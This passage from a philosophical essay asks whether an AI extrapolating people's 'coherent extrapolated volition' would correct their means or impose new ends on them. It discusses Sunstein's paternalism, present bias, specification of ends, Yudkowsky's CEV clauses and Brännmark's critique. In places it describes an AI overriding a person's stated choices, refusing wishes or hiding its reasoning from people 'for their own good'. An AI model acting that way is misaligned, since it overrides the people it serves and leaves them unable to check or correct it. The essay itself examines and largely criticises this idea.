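Here *U*(*z*) is 1 if the architect prefers *z* and 0 otherwise, *V*(*z*) is the same for the chooser, and *φ* is the weight the architect gives to their own preference. *φ* would be 0 for an architect who cared only about what the chooser would want. Grossmann estimates that *φ* was about one-third.

Architects' own tastes don't fully explain what they impose either. When architect and chooser both preferred the safe payment, the architect imposed it 79.6% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, the architect imposed it only 52.2% of the time. Grossmann suggests that some options seem right to impose regardless of what anyone prefers, perhaps because the chooser can't regret them.

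An extrapolator can thus be right about what someone would want and still not act on it faithfully. People also don't always correct errors they can see. About 80% of Grossmann's architects gave choosers the missing information when they could, but those who imposed an option were 29.7 percentage points less likely to do so. Architects were also less likely to inform choosers when they expected the choosers' mistakes to favor the architects' own preferred option.

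## How an end is described, and at what time

In Grossmann's experiments, an architect who preferred the safe €15 could impose it on someone who wanted the lottery and say that this person really wanted to do well out of the experiment. That claim would probably be true, but it would be just as true if the architect had imposed the lottery. Whether someone is correcting means or overriding ends depends partly on how they describe the ends.

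### Broad and narrow descriptions

Sunstein concedes that whether paternalism is about means or ends depends on how the person's end is described. If the end is "for life to go well", he writes, even the most ambitious paternalism is about means, since every paternalist expects to make the person's life go better. If the end is to smoke this cigarette right now, many and perhaps all forms of paternalism are about ends.

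An end can be described narrowly, broadly, or anywhere in between. A man lighting a cigarette after dinner may want to smoke that cigarette, to enjoy a smoke, to enjoy the evening, and to have a pleasant life. If his wife hides the packet and pours him a glass of wine, she defeats the first two aims and may well serve the others. All of these descriptions can be true of him at the same time, so we can't choose between them by asking which is accurate.

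An extrapolator can present any result as a correction of means by describing the end broadly enough. If Fred's end is a diamond, an extrapolator that gives him a piano has replaced his end. If his end is to own something beautiful, the piano is arguably a better means to it, and if his end is a good life, the piano is what the extrapolator thinks a good life contains. A broad enough description is always available, because whatever an idealized self wants, it presumably wants as part of a good life. The claim that extrapolation corrects only means could then never be false, and an official who forces people to attend church could make the same claim.

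Very narrow descriptions are easier to rule out. Most smokers would lose interest in a cigarette that gave no pleasure and relieved no craving, so smoking it isn't their end, just as box A wasn't Fred's. The problem with very broad descriptions is that they leave out how much weight a person gives to each end. We can't tell from "for life to go well" how much pleasure someone would give up for better health.

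### The same ends with different weights

A helper who agrees with someone on a complete list of their ends can still get the weights wrong. Suppose a smoker cares only about pleasure, which he weights at 0.7, and health, which he weights at 0.3. He scores smoking at 8 out of 10 for pleasure and 2 for health, and quitting at 3 for pleasure and 9 for health. Smoking gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and quitting gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.8, so he smokes.

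His doctor could try to change the result in several ways:

| Change | Smoking | Quitting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Smoking scores 1 for health, not 2 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Quitting scores 6 for pleasure, not 3 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Pleasure weighs 0.4 and health 0.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 |

In the second row, the doctor tells him that smoking is worse for his health than he thought. This corrects his belief, but he goes on smoking. Even if smoking scored 0 for health, it would still score 5.6 overall, so with these weights nothing he could learn about the harm of smoking would make him quit.

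The third row also involves correcting a belief, but this time the correction changes his choice. Perhaps he expects life without cigarettes to be miserable, and the doctor knows that former smokers mostly enjoy themselves once withdrawal has passed. If that is true of him too, he was wrong about how to get the pleasure he wants, and quitting serves the ends he already has.

In the last row, his beliefs and his list of ends stay the same, but the weights are different. This changes an end. The change is easy to miss because he and the doctor still agree that he cares only about pleasure and health. Describing an extrapolator as only helping him balance the two would fit the third and fourth rows equally well.

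A very small change in weights can also reverse the decision. Smoking and quitting score equally when pleasure has a weight of about 0.58, so a man who gives it 0.60 smokes and a man who gives it 0.55 quits. Nobody can measure people's weights that precisely. An extrapolator that slightly overestimates how much someone cares about health could therefore reverse a close decision without detecting that it had changed his ends.

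### Present bias

So far the smoker's weights have been the same every day, but often they change. Sunstein describes a person who at one time wants to smoke, drink and eat a lot, and who later wishes they had made none of these choices. To say whether an intervention respects this person's ends, we have to say which time we mean.

Economists commonly represent the problem with a simple model of present bias. A person counts what happens today at its full value and multiplies the value of everything later by a factor *β* between 0 and 1:

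*V* = *u*₀ + *β*(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is the value of what happens today, *u*₁ the value of what happens tomorrow, and so on. Fuller versions also discount each further day of delay. Suppose *β* is 0.5, and a woman can choose between something worth 6 on Tuesday and something worth 10 on Wednesday.

| | 6 on Tuesday | 10 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from Monday | 3 | 5 |
| Seen from Tuesday | 6 | 5 |

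On Monday both options are in the future, so she halves both and prefers to wait for the 10. On Tuesday she halves only the 10, so she takes the 6, though she has learned nothing new since Monday.

Impatience alone doesn't produce this reversal. If she halved an option's value for each day of delay, the options would be worth 3 and 2.5 on Monday, and 6 and 5 on Tuesday. She would prefer the 6 on both days. She would be extremely impatient but consistent, as Le Grand's Jane may be.

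If *β* is an error rather than a preference, a helper can remove it in the same way as a false probability. Without it, the 10 is worth more to her than the 6 on both days, so a helper who makes her wait is correcting means. One reason to call *β* an error is that only the date changed. Another is that people often try to restrain themselves in advance. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

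But her inconsistency shows only that Monday's ranking and Tuesday's can't both be right. We could make her consistent by removing *β*, or by having her halve values for every day of delay, in which case she would always take the 6. To prefer the patient version, we need a further reason to trust Monday's judgment. She may think more clearly when nothing tempting is within reach. But she may also be unable to imagine on Monday how much she will want the 6, just as people who have recently eaten find it easy to plan a strict diet.

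If *β* is a preference, it is part of her ends, and her ends differ between Monday and Tuesday. A helper who refuses her the 6 on Tuesday is then an ends paternalist. But a helper who locks it away on Monday, when she would rather wait, serves the ends she has at the time. Since she gets the 10 either way, a helper could avoid the charge of ends paternalism just by acting early. That seems too easy unless she asked for the lock, as Ulysses asked to be tied to the mast.

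Sunstein doesn't treat all impatience as an error. He says that people may reasonably strike different balances between present and future, and that 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds make different trade-offs for excellent reasons. He also reports a brain-imaging study by the psychologist Jason Mitchell and colleagues, who looked at a region that is especially active when people think about themselves. In shortsighted people, it responded almost identically when they predicted their own future enjoyment and when they predicted another person's present enjoyment. Sunstein suggests that impatient people may not be sufficiently concerned about their own future. But the scan can't show how much concern is sufficient. The same result could come from failing to imagine the future vividly, which is an error, or from imagining it well enough and caring less about it.

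Procrastination is a better case for the means view, because it often involves a false belief. Suppose joining a pension plan would take Edna 6 units of effort on the day she does it, and each day of delay would reduce her later pension by 1 unit. With *β* at 0.5, she counts joining today as a loss of 6 and joining tomorrow as a loss of only 0.5 × (6 + 1) = 3.5. She therefore decides to join tomorrow, wrongly believing that she will. The next day the calculation is the same, so she puts it off again, and after a year she has lost 365 units of pension to avoid 6 units of effort.

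Edna mistakenly believes each day that she will join the next. If she realized that she would delay for more than six days, she would see that she would lose more than 6 by waiting, even by her own biased calculation, and she would join today. A helper can tell her this without changing *β*. Enrolling her automatically gives the same result, so it serves her ends whether *β* is an error or a preference. The woman who takes the 6 on Tuesday, however, may have no false belief to correct.

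### Aggregate welfare over time

For the hard cases of procrastination and time inconsistency, Sunstein suggests setting aside the means-or-ends question because it isn't tractable. He would instead ask what promotes people's aggregate welfare over time, taking all relevant values into account, on the theory that this is the end they really care about. In the example, the 6 on Tuesday and the 10 on Wednesday both count at full value, so the woman should wait.

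This often gives a sensible answer. In a study Sunstein cites, farmers in western Kenya were failing to make profitable investments in fertilizer. A small, time-limited discount led more of them to invest, and the researchers estimated that it raised welfare more than either large subsidies or no intervention. The gain was mostly money, which a farmer can use for nearly any purpose, so it hardly matters how anyone describes the farmers' ends.

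Where the gain is less flexible, the proposal considerably weakens Sunstein's position. It more or less answers the question, since "aggregate welfare over time" is very close to "for life to go well", and he has already conceded that every intervention counts as a correction of means when the end is that general. He would have preferred to avoid ends paternalism altogether, but in these cases he can no longer tell whether he has. They include smoking, saving and exercise, which are among the main reasons for wanting paternalism.

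It is also doubtful that everyone has this end, since some people care less about their later years. Scoccia would say that treating them otherwise imposes the value of prudence on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes two versions of the idea that rational people try to satisfy their desires as fully as possible. One counts only their present desires, and the other counts all the desires they will have over their lives. Counting future desires fits the common belief that reason requires prudence, but it can look like an unstable compromise. If it doesn't matter when a desire occurs, one can ask why it matters whose desire it is, and the argument for prudence starts to become an argument for impartial concern for everyone. Counting only present desires avoids this problem. So a helper who adds up welfare over a whole life relies on a disputed theory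 of what people have reason to want.

Sunstein means to define welfare by what choosers think would make their lives go well, rather than by what a paternalist thinks would. But a smoker may think at 20 that a good life is short and full of pleasure, and at 60 that it is long and healthy. To total his welfare, a paternalist must use one of these views or combine them, and the smoker's own view at any given time can't settle which. If the paternalist uses an independent standard to decide, then the paternalist is defining the smoker's welfare.

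Sunstein accepts that officials may find it very hard to work out what promotes aggregate welfare over time, and takes this as a reason to prefer soft paternalism. Being able to opt out easily limits the damage if the officials are wrong. In these cases, the ability to opt out protects people much more than the distinction between means and ends does.

### Making vague ends specific

A distinction in David Wiggins's paper on Aristotle, *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1980), helps explain why "for life to go well" is such an unhelpful description. Wiggins separates two ways in which something can serve an end. A cloak is a means of keeping warm because it causes a result that we can describe without mentioning cloaks. Other things are constituents of an end, meaning that having them is part of achieving it. For a keen angler, fishing is part of a good life, not just a means to one.

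A GPS deals with means of the first kind. An extrapolator that swaps Fred's diamond for a piano may be replacing one constituent of a good life with another. Calling both "means to a good life" hides the difference. If diamonds are part of what Fred now considers a good life, removing them changes his conception of the good.

Wiggins also thinks that working out what an end consists of is an intellectual task. This conflicts with the common view that ends are fixed and we deliberate only about how to reach them. Metapsychology's review of the anthology *Varieties of Practical Reasoning* calls this the most common objection to that view and "surely correct", and lists Wiggins and the philosopher Aurel Kolnai among those who make it. Kolnai goes furthest, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites him for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

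Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, illustrates the task with Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s. It promised passengers a programmable seat that would take them to their destination without stops or changes. A commuter stuck in traffic might say that someone should build it. But nobody could yet order parts for it, because the description was too vague to build from. The designers had to finish deciding what they wanted before they could look for means.

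Many personal ends are just as vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason observes that people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear about what this requires of them. In *Specifying ends*, Henry Richardson (1994) calls making such an end more definite "specification", and treats it as an alternative both to applying a rule and to reasoning from ends to means.

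On reflection, the smoker might decide that the pleasure he values is relaxed evenings with his friends. By that measure smoking scores 7 and quitting scores 6, since his friends would still come. With his old weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and his old scores for health, smoking now gets 5.5 overall and quitting gets 6.9. He has learned no new fact about cigarettes, and he still cares more about pleasure than about health. Relaxed evenings are what he now takes pleasure to mean in his own life, so they aren't an end from outside, and quitting isn't a newly discovered means to a fixed end.

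Specification can also remove a conflict that weighing would leave in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning* discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. It seems wrong for him to settle this by finding out which he wants more. He might instead come to think that loyalty to his country can include resisting the occupation from home. The entry describes the competing considerations in such reasoning as "not so much compared as transformed".

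Some changes of mind about ends replace an end rather than specify it. In his review of Richardson's book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Eugene Garver gives the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor, sees what that involves, and finds law school more attractive. This person has dropped one end for another that now seems better. One rough test for specification is whether achieving the more definite end would also achieve the vague one. A relaxed evening passes as a specification of pleasure because it is a pleasure, while a legal career fails as a specification of becoming a doctor because it doesn't make someone a doctor.

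The test rules out the piano if Fred's end is a diamond. If he wanted only "something beautiful", it rules out very little, and an extrapolator could present its own choice as a specification of that end just as easily as a means to it. There are no clear criteria for specifying an end well. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* gives Richardson's answer to the charge that the choice is arbitrary, which is that one should choose the version that fits best with all one's other ends. That narrows the options, but several versions may fit about equally well, particularly for someone with no settled ranking of their ends.

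Garver suggests that Mill and Sidgwick had a practical motive for denying that people can reason about ends, which was to protect people from having to defend their ends in public. Means paternalists have a similar motive for taking ends as given, since a helper who is allowed to reason about other people's ends might conclude that those people have reasoned badly. Richardson guards against this by letting the person deliberating decide when the matter is settled, whether or not the result is the most coherent one. If the smoker thinks it over and decides that pleasure, for him, includes the cigarette after dinner, an extrapolator can't overrule him by finding a version of pleasure that fits better with his other ends.

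## What each step of extrapolation changes

An idealized self differs from the actual person in several ways, only some of which may change the person's ends. In Yudkowsky's formula, we would know more, think faster, be closer to the people we wish we were, and have spent longer growing up together. He compares the calculation to upgrading your mind by inserting new knowledge, having you think for a year, and seeing what your opinions were after you had grown up for fifty years. Together, these changes would probably alter some of your ends as well as your choice of means.

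In a mailing-list message of June 2004, *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky adds that the question is what extrapolated humankind would decide, not just what it would want. A decision depends on beliefs, reasoning, ends and the weights of those ends, so we can't tell from the decision alone which of them has changed. To find out, we have to examine the clauses one at a time.

### Knowing more

Learning which box holds the diamond changes Fred's probabilities but not his values. Adding knowledge is harder when the person would refuse to believe the new fact. If an AI told a fundamentalist Christian that there is no God, for example, he would probably shout at it. A reply posted under Stuart Armstrong's essay *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (2014) suggests that, instead of being told new facts, the idealized self would simply expect each action to have the results that the AI expects.

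This is close to replacing *p* and keeping *u*, but a person can't always keep the same ends. Suppose the Christian wants above all to obey God, and the AI is right that there is no God. His idealized self can no longer pursue that end, and correct expectations don't determine what he would care about instead.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that knowledge changes ends in general. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief might, with a different education and culture, have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. One commenter replies that the essay mistakes means for ends, because mathematicians prove theorems for status or because they like a puzzle, so nothing fundamental has to change between feeding a tribe and doing mathematics. That could be true of a man who hunts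 for status, but not of one who loves hunting, unless we describe his end so broadly that mathematics would satisfy it too.

The essay also points out that you wouldn't watch a film if you already knew it. The commenters have a better answer here, which is essentially Railton's. The idealized self has to say what the present person should want, and people often recommend films they don't want to see again. On this view, the clause doesn't destroy ends that depend on not knowing something, such as enjoying suspense.

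The forum exchange *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* describes a variant of the diamond case in which Fred knows nothing about the diamond and likes blue boxes only because his ancestors could always trade one to a jeweler for food. He then has no false belief about what is in the box. If learning where his liking came from makes him lose it, the knowledge has changed one of his ends, because it hasn't given him a better way to get anything he wanted.

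Even the hunter-gatherer Fred, who would need years of education to design an AI, has some ends that already apply to the task. He doesn't know what a solar system or a paperclip is, but Yudkowsky is surely right that he wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Rejecting that design for him corrects means. Choosing a design for him is different, because Yudkowsky expects that versions of Fred whose lives had diverged would probably write different AIs. If they had all learned the same facts, they must differ in something other than knowledge.

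### Thinking faster

Suppose you plan to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Yudkowsky says that with an extra week of thought, you would find and prefer an elegant method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. You still want the banana, so only your reasoning has improved. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, defend a similar standard for AI systems. They would judge a system's advice by how well its results serve the user's goal, not by whether the user likes it, and the three-rope method does well by that standard.

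You could also spend the week thinking about whether you should want the banana. Yudkowsky later restated his theory in the Arbital article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which describes this kind of improvement as considering more arguments and assessing whether they are valid. In one of its examples, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations would dissuade him. If he wants revenge to keep his own family safe, the talk may show him that revenge is a bad means. If he wants the Capulets to suffer for its own sake, the talk leads him to give up an end, or at least to value it less than peace.

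Some arguments change people's minds without being good arguments. Arbital's extreme case is a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. An extrapolator therefore has to separate valid arguments from merely persuasive ones, and Arbital's proposal is to do this using conditions that the person would endorse. It is also easy to check whether the ropes reach the banana, but there is no equivalent check for an argument about revenge.

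### Becoming the people we wish we were

Yudkowsky observes that everyone has parts of themselves they would change if they could. In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. When we look into Fred's mind, we find that he simply hates Steve and that the reason he gives is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone. Celestial beings are a local myth, but if Fred stopped believing in them, he would still wish to be free of hatred, and the wish would grow stronger. If he hated less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

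The example combines two changes. In one, Fred learns his real motive. This only corrects a belief, but it might be enough to stop him, because he already believes that hatred never justifies killing. Arbital gives a similar example, in which a person thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. He changes his mind when he sees a printout of his emotions that shows a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes.

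Yudkowsky's other change is to imagine Fred with less hatred, which alters Fred's weights. Yudkowsky more or less says this when he writes that some impulses would play "lesser relative roles" in the people we wished we were.

The new weights come from Fred's own wish, so Ben-Moshe would call this correction internal. But Fred both hates Steve and wishes he didn't, and an extrapolator needs some reason to side with the wish. Arbital leaves open which parts of the self should control the others. A comment under Armstrong's essay suggests two tests for a heroin addict's craving: whether the addict's earlier self would have wanted it removed, and whether the addict would be glad to be without it if little else about them changed. Most addicts would probably pass both. The second test proves less than the first, though, because a man who had lost all interest in music might be glad of the free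 time.

The clause doesn't necessarily make people kinder either. A man who thinks he is too soft-hearted may wish he were ruthless, and becoming more the person he wished he were would make him crueler. Yudkowsky doubts that most people have no wish to be better, but admits he is relying on intuition.

The murder example is also slightly misleading, because there is a good reason to prevent the murder that has nothing to do with Fred. Yudkowsky asks only whether killing Steve would help Fred, but it is hard to answer that without being influenced by the harm to Steve. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) replaced the murder with a wedding. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. He is really attracted to her because she reminds him of his mother, and if that attraction faded, he would be disgusted with his earlier self. By the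 reasoning Yudkowsky applied to the murder, Fred's volition doesn't include marrying Susie.

Goertzel says he would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him and told him it was what he really wanted. He adds that Fred could develop into many different people, so whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie may depend on how the AI weights them. I suspect most readers accept the verdict about Steve but reject the one about Susie, which suggests that their view of murder influenced them more than the method of extrapolation did.

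### Growing up together

People predictably influence one another, so Yudkowsky thinks the AI should try to predict those influences too, including the social forces that make people nicer. He doesn't want it to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. The AI might judge some influences not worth including, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

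This clause has the widest effects of the four. Spending decades with other people can change anyone's beliefs, reasoning, weights and ends, and much of the change won't come from argument. The choice of which influences to include also partly determines which ends people acquire, even if the AI bases that choice on people's own ideas about niceness. Yudkowsky's later list on Arbital omits this clause and includes only more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge, with some increase in self-control.

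The clause about growing up together also makes agreement harder to interpret. Yudkowsky hopes that people's extrapolated wishes would often coincide, partly because many disagreements come from different guesses about the facts. If knowing more were enough to make two enemies agree, that would be some evidence that they had shared ends all along. But if they agreed only after growing up together, they might have acquired those ends in the process.

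Armstrong doubts that more extrapolation would bring agreement. He says a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbors in much the same way, but they vote differently, and with complete power they would design very different universes. He thinks the wish to be better people draws on these distant ideals, and that the phrase "had grown up farther together" only obscures the difficulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom commenters quote in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, calls convergence on reflection a "thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that supports human flourishing, doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint either.

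Yudkowsky's proposal can work without complete agreement. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, people's extrapolated wishes agree about not being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI prevents the paperclips and doesn't intervene over toppings. This keeps the AI out of many disputes about ends. But extrapolated people may agree on something that actual people don't yet want.

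| Clause | What it changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Beliefs, sometimes ends | Fred still wants the diamond when he learns where it is, but an end that rests on a false belief may disappear. |
| Thought faster | Reasoning, sometimes weights or ends | More thought finds a better way to get the banana, but it may also weaken a wish for revenge. |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Mostly weights | Fred's hatred of Steve counts for less because Fred wants to be free of it. |
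| Had grown up farther together | Beliefs, reasoning, weights and ends | Living among other people affects what we care about as well as what we know. |

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky describes extrapolations using three rough measures, which he expected to replace with something better, rather than sorting them into means and ends. One measure is distance, which is short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolated volition, medium if they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. Distance also depends on how firm the steps leading to the conclusion are.

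Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. For instance, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance. Muddle is how much the volition contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one, but complain indignantly if you didn't.

Distance can seem like a practical version of the line between means and ends. Fred would readily agree to take box B, which corrects his means. At the other extreme, Yudkowsky describes a case in which our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Acting on that would give us a new end.

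A correction of means can depend on reasoning far beyond what the person now understands. Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest route through fifty towns, and the proof that a certain route is the shortest fills a thousand pages. She might need years of mathematical training to follow the proof, and perhaps never could. Giving her the route still serves the end she has now.

Even a small step of extrapolation can change a person's ends. The smoker who gives pleasure a weight of 0.60 might readily agree that he would give it 0.55 if he were a little calmer, which on the earlier figures is enough to make him quit. Similarly, suppose a woman takes sugar in her tea but readily believes that after a month she would prefer it without. Someone who leaves the sugar out today is following the preference she would come to have instead of the one she has now.

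Yudkowsky's remarks about Fred and Steve reveal another mismatch. He calls Fred's volition medium-distance, but suspects that we would regard it as short-distance, like the choice of box B, if people routinely modified their own minds. The change to Fred's hatred would be the same, but we would be more used to such changes.

Distance seems to measure how easily people can check an extrapolation before someone acts on it, which is useful whether the extrapolation concerns means or ends. The driver can't check the proof, but she can see on her odometer that the new route is shorter than her old one. She would have no similar way to check whether she ought to value cheesecake.

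Spread and muddle have more to do with whether a person has a definite end at all. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about what kind of person you want to be may affect hundreds of other decisions. Extrapolation can also make a choice predictable when you are unsure about it now. You might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but predictably move to Australia if you were nicer.

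Arbital illustrates muddle with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could see what this person picks when offered all three at once, or let them choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. The helper could also work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular, and return to the simpler methods if the answer depended heavily on how the circularity was explained. But giving pepperoni to a vegetarian because it would taste best wouldn't help. A helper who follows these suggestions respects the ends that a person definitely has, such as avoiding meat and poison, without claiming to have discovered their favorite topping.

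### Friends and genies

Yudkowsky wants friends to extrapolate each other's volition only a short distance, because people extrapolate too unreliably and have evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in one another's lives "for their own good". He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He mentions parents and children as an exception, but calls such exceptions dangerous.

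This rule is stricter than a rule against ends paternalism in some cases and looser in others. It stops a friend from handing Fred box B if Fred has heard the argument and still wants box A. It would let the friend leave out the sugar, as long as the tea drinker readily agreed.

Yudkowsky thinks machines need different precautions. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred indignantly orders it to stop talking back. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. He doesn't fully explain why the precautions differ, but his warning about friends suggests part of the answer. A superintelligent AI might predict Fred far better than a friend could, and it need not share the human urge to meddle. It could also grant wishes that no friend could, so mere obedience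 would be much more dangerous.

In the genie example, refusing a deadly wish serves one of Fred's present ends, since he presumably wants to live. The example doesn't show that the genie may act on ends he would acquire after years of education. A machine's power is also a reason for more caution about his ends, since Fred can ignore a friend who misjudges him but may not be able to avoid a superintelligence that makes the same mistake.

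Yudkowsky's AI would also lack a safeguard that friends have, because people couldn't see its reasoning and so couldn't point out where it goes wrong. He guesses that it would harm people if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. He insists that its conclusions would have no moral authority, and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match them. Fred's present decision would count for something in the calculation, but his future self's predictable horror could outweigh it.

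### "Stop" and "do this"

To limit the influence of distant selves, Yudkowsky proposes that the AI give less weight to any conclusion as distance and spread increase, with "do this" losing weight much faster than "don't do that". If our distant selves would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying all the cheesecakes. Similarly, ruling out a narrow range of futures would take less agreement among people than steering humanity into one.

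Within two days of writing these rules, he had come to regard them as optional and decided that the initial design shouldn't include them if they would make it too hard for people to replace it with a better one. But the asymmetry is still worth considering on its own.

Forbidding an option can do less damage than requiring one if the AI is mistaken. Suppose Fred has three options, which he values at 10, 9 and 2. If the AI wrongly forbids his favorite, he can take the next best and loses 1. If it wrongly makes him take the worst, he loses 8. A prohibition also replaces less of his judgment, because he still chooses among the remaining options by his own weights. The smaller loss depends on his having a good alternative. If his only options are worth 10 and 2, he loses 8 whether the AI forbids the better one or orders him to take the worse one.

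The asymmetry therefore makes interference less extensive, but doesn't make it means paternalism. Goertzel's Fred could still marry anyone except Susie, but she is the person he wants to marry. Sunstein's example of hard ends paternalism, a criminal ban on same-sex relations, also only forbids something. Yudkowsky bases the distant selves' veto on the claim that we would predictably regret what we are about to do. As with the woman of 60 who wishes she had never smoked, the regret might come from ends we don't yet have.

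### Agreeing to the procedure in advance

Under Yudkowsky's formula, our wishes also determine how the extrapolation is done, since they should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before working out Fred's volition, the AI would determine which of his desires he wants it to include. If Fred wants it to ignore his hatred of Steve, it will.

The process can also repeat. The AI can work out what Fred would call wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then how that wiser Fred would define it, and so on, keeping track of the increasing distance from the current Fred. This avoids the circularity of defining wisdom as whatever Fred would call wisdom if he were wiser. Yudkowsky says that the extrapolation has to start from the current self and work upward, without help from an endpoint it hasn't reached.

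This is probably his best reply to the charge that extrapolation imposes ends on people. If the procedure is the one Fred wants, he seems to have no more reason to complain about the result than a driver who has switched on a GPS. Arbital makes a similar point about two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both might accept one that reasons well about evidence and finds the answer itself.

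The electron has a mass whether or not anyone agrees on how to measure it, and the scientists accept the method because they expect it to find that mass. If there is no such independent answer about what Fred should value, agreeing to a method is more like agreeing to abide by a vote, where people can accept the result without coming to share the winners' opinions.

It is also unclear whether Fred has agreed to anything. Yudkowsky's AI would use a model of Fred's mind to infer how he would want to be extrapolated, without needing to ask him. Goertzel suspects that most people would be wary if asked. An inferred endorsement is another case of consent that nobody has given, so Enoch's doubts about hypothetical consent apply to it.

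But suppose Fred does sign a statement telling the AI to give him whatever he would want after years of education, and it brings him a piano. Because he authorized this, the AI has respected his sovereignty much more than if it had never asked. But the piano still isn't one of his ends. If a patient authorizes a surgeon to do whatever proves necessary, the surgeon may amputate her leg with her permission, but giving permission doesn't make her want to lose it.

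Advance agreement does more if Fred values living as his wiser self would want for its own sake, and values it more than diamonds. The piano then serves an end he has now. Describing his end as "for life to go well" would be a trick, but here Fred has chosen a definite standard and is willing to give things up for it. However, how much he would give up is part of the end, and he may not know that until he sees the result.

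Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which ancient Greeks build such a machine, look at what it will do, and are horrified that the future contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they go ahead anyway, they must care more about following their wiser selves than about glory, and if they want to switch it off, the reverse is true. Yudkowsky is reluctant to let people in the past block the future in this way, and points out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. That is a good reason to think that their ends were mistaken, but overriding mistaken ends is still ends paternalism.

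## Whether reflection finds values or makes new ones

Reflection may uncover ends we already have but haven't noticed, in which case a helper who acts on them is correcting our means. Or it may create ends we don't have yet, in which case the helper is an ends paternalist.

Ordinary life offers examples of both finding values and forming new ones. A lawyer may notice that she has dreaded Mondays for ten years and cheers up whenever a case settles early, and conclude that she never cared about the law and only wanted to please her father. She has learned something about herself from evidence that was there before she thought about it. A man who takes in a stray dog because nobody else will may adore it a year later, but that love is new and not something he discovered he had all along.

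Reflection might also reveal truths about value that hold regardless of what anyone believes. But a helper who acted on these truths against a person's present ends would still be overriding those ends, as with Scoccia's miser.

### Brännmark's argument

The philosopher Johan Brännmark argues that for many choices there is nothing in the person for reflection to find. His argument has five steps:

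1. Means paternalists think that people's everyday choices often defeat their own ends, so they need a definite set of ends to compare the choices with.
2. Since they distrust the choices themselves, they have to use the ends of a rational, informed and self-controlled version of the person.
3. The experiments they cite show that people partly construct their preferences on the spot, and construct different ones depending on the wording and the setting.
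4. So a person has no definite set of preferences from which to start the idealization, and no way of carrying it out is uniquely the right one.
5. For many choices, then, there is no fact about what the idealized self would prefer. Studying the person more closely wouldn't help, because the gap is in the facts and not in our knowledge of them.

The second step needs some defense, since means paternalists could try to do without an idealized self and rely on what people say they want in calm moments. Brännmark doubts that this is enough. Someone who says she would rather eat healthily and then orders a burger may only be saying what she thinks respectable people say. Experiments also show that people depart from a formal model of rational choice, but we can call the departures mistakes only if real people have some reason to follow the model. Finally, a policy that treats everyone alike can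 serve everyone's own ends only if those ends are similar. Idealization might make them more similar, because people who make fewer errors may disagree less.

Means paternalists can hardly reject the third step, because it comes from their own evidence. Sunstein and Thaler wrote in 2003 that the influence of context makes it unclear what "preferences" means. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that their later book *Nudge* still uses purified preferences as its standard.

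Conly replies to the fourth step that most of the instability concerns means, since people know their ends but not how to achieve them, which makes them easy to sway. Brännmark answers that people can know their ends without having ranked them. Most people could list health, pleasure, freedom and companionship among the things they value. But a means paternalist needs to know whether someone prefers a somewhat longer, healthier life to a somewhat shorter one with more good food, and few people have had to decide that. They choose between an apple and a chocolate bar, and the balance between health and pleasure in their lives depends largely on which such choices they happen to face.

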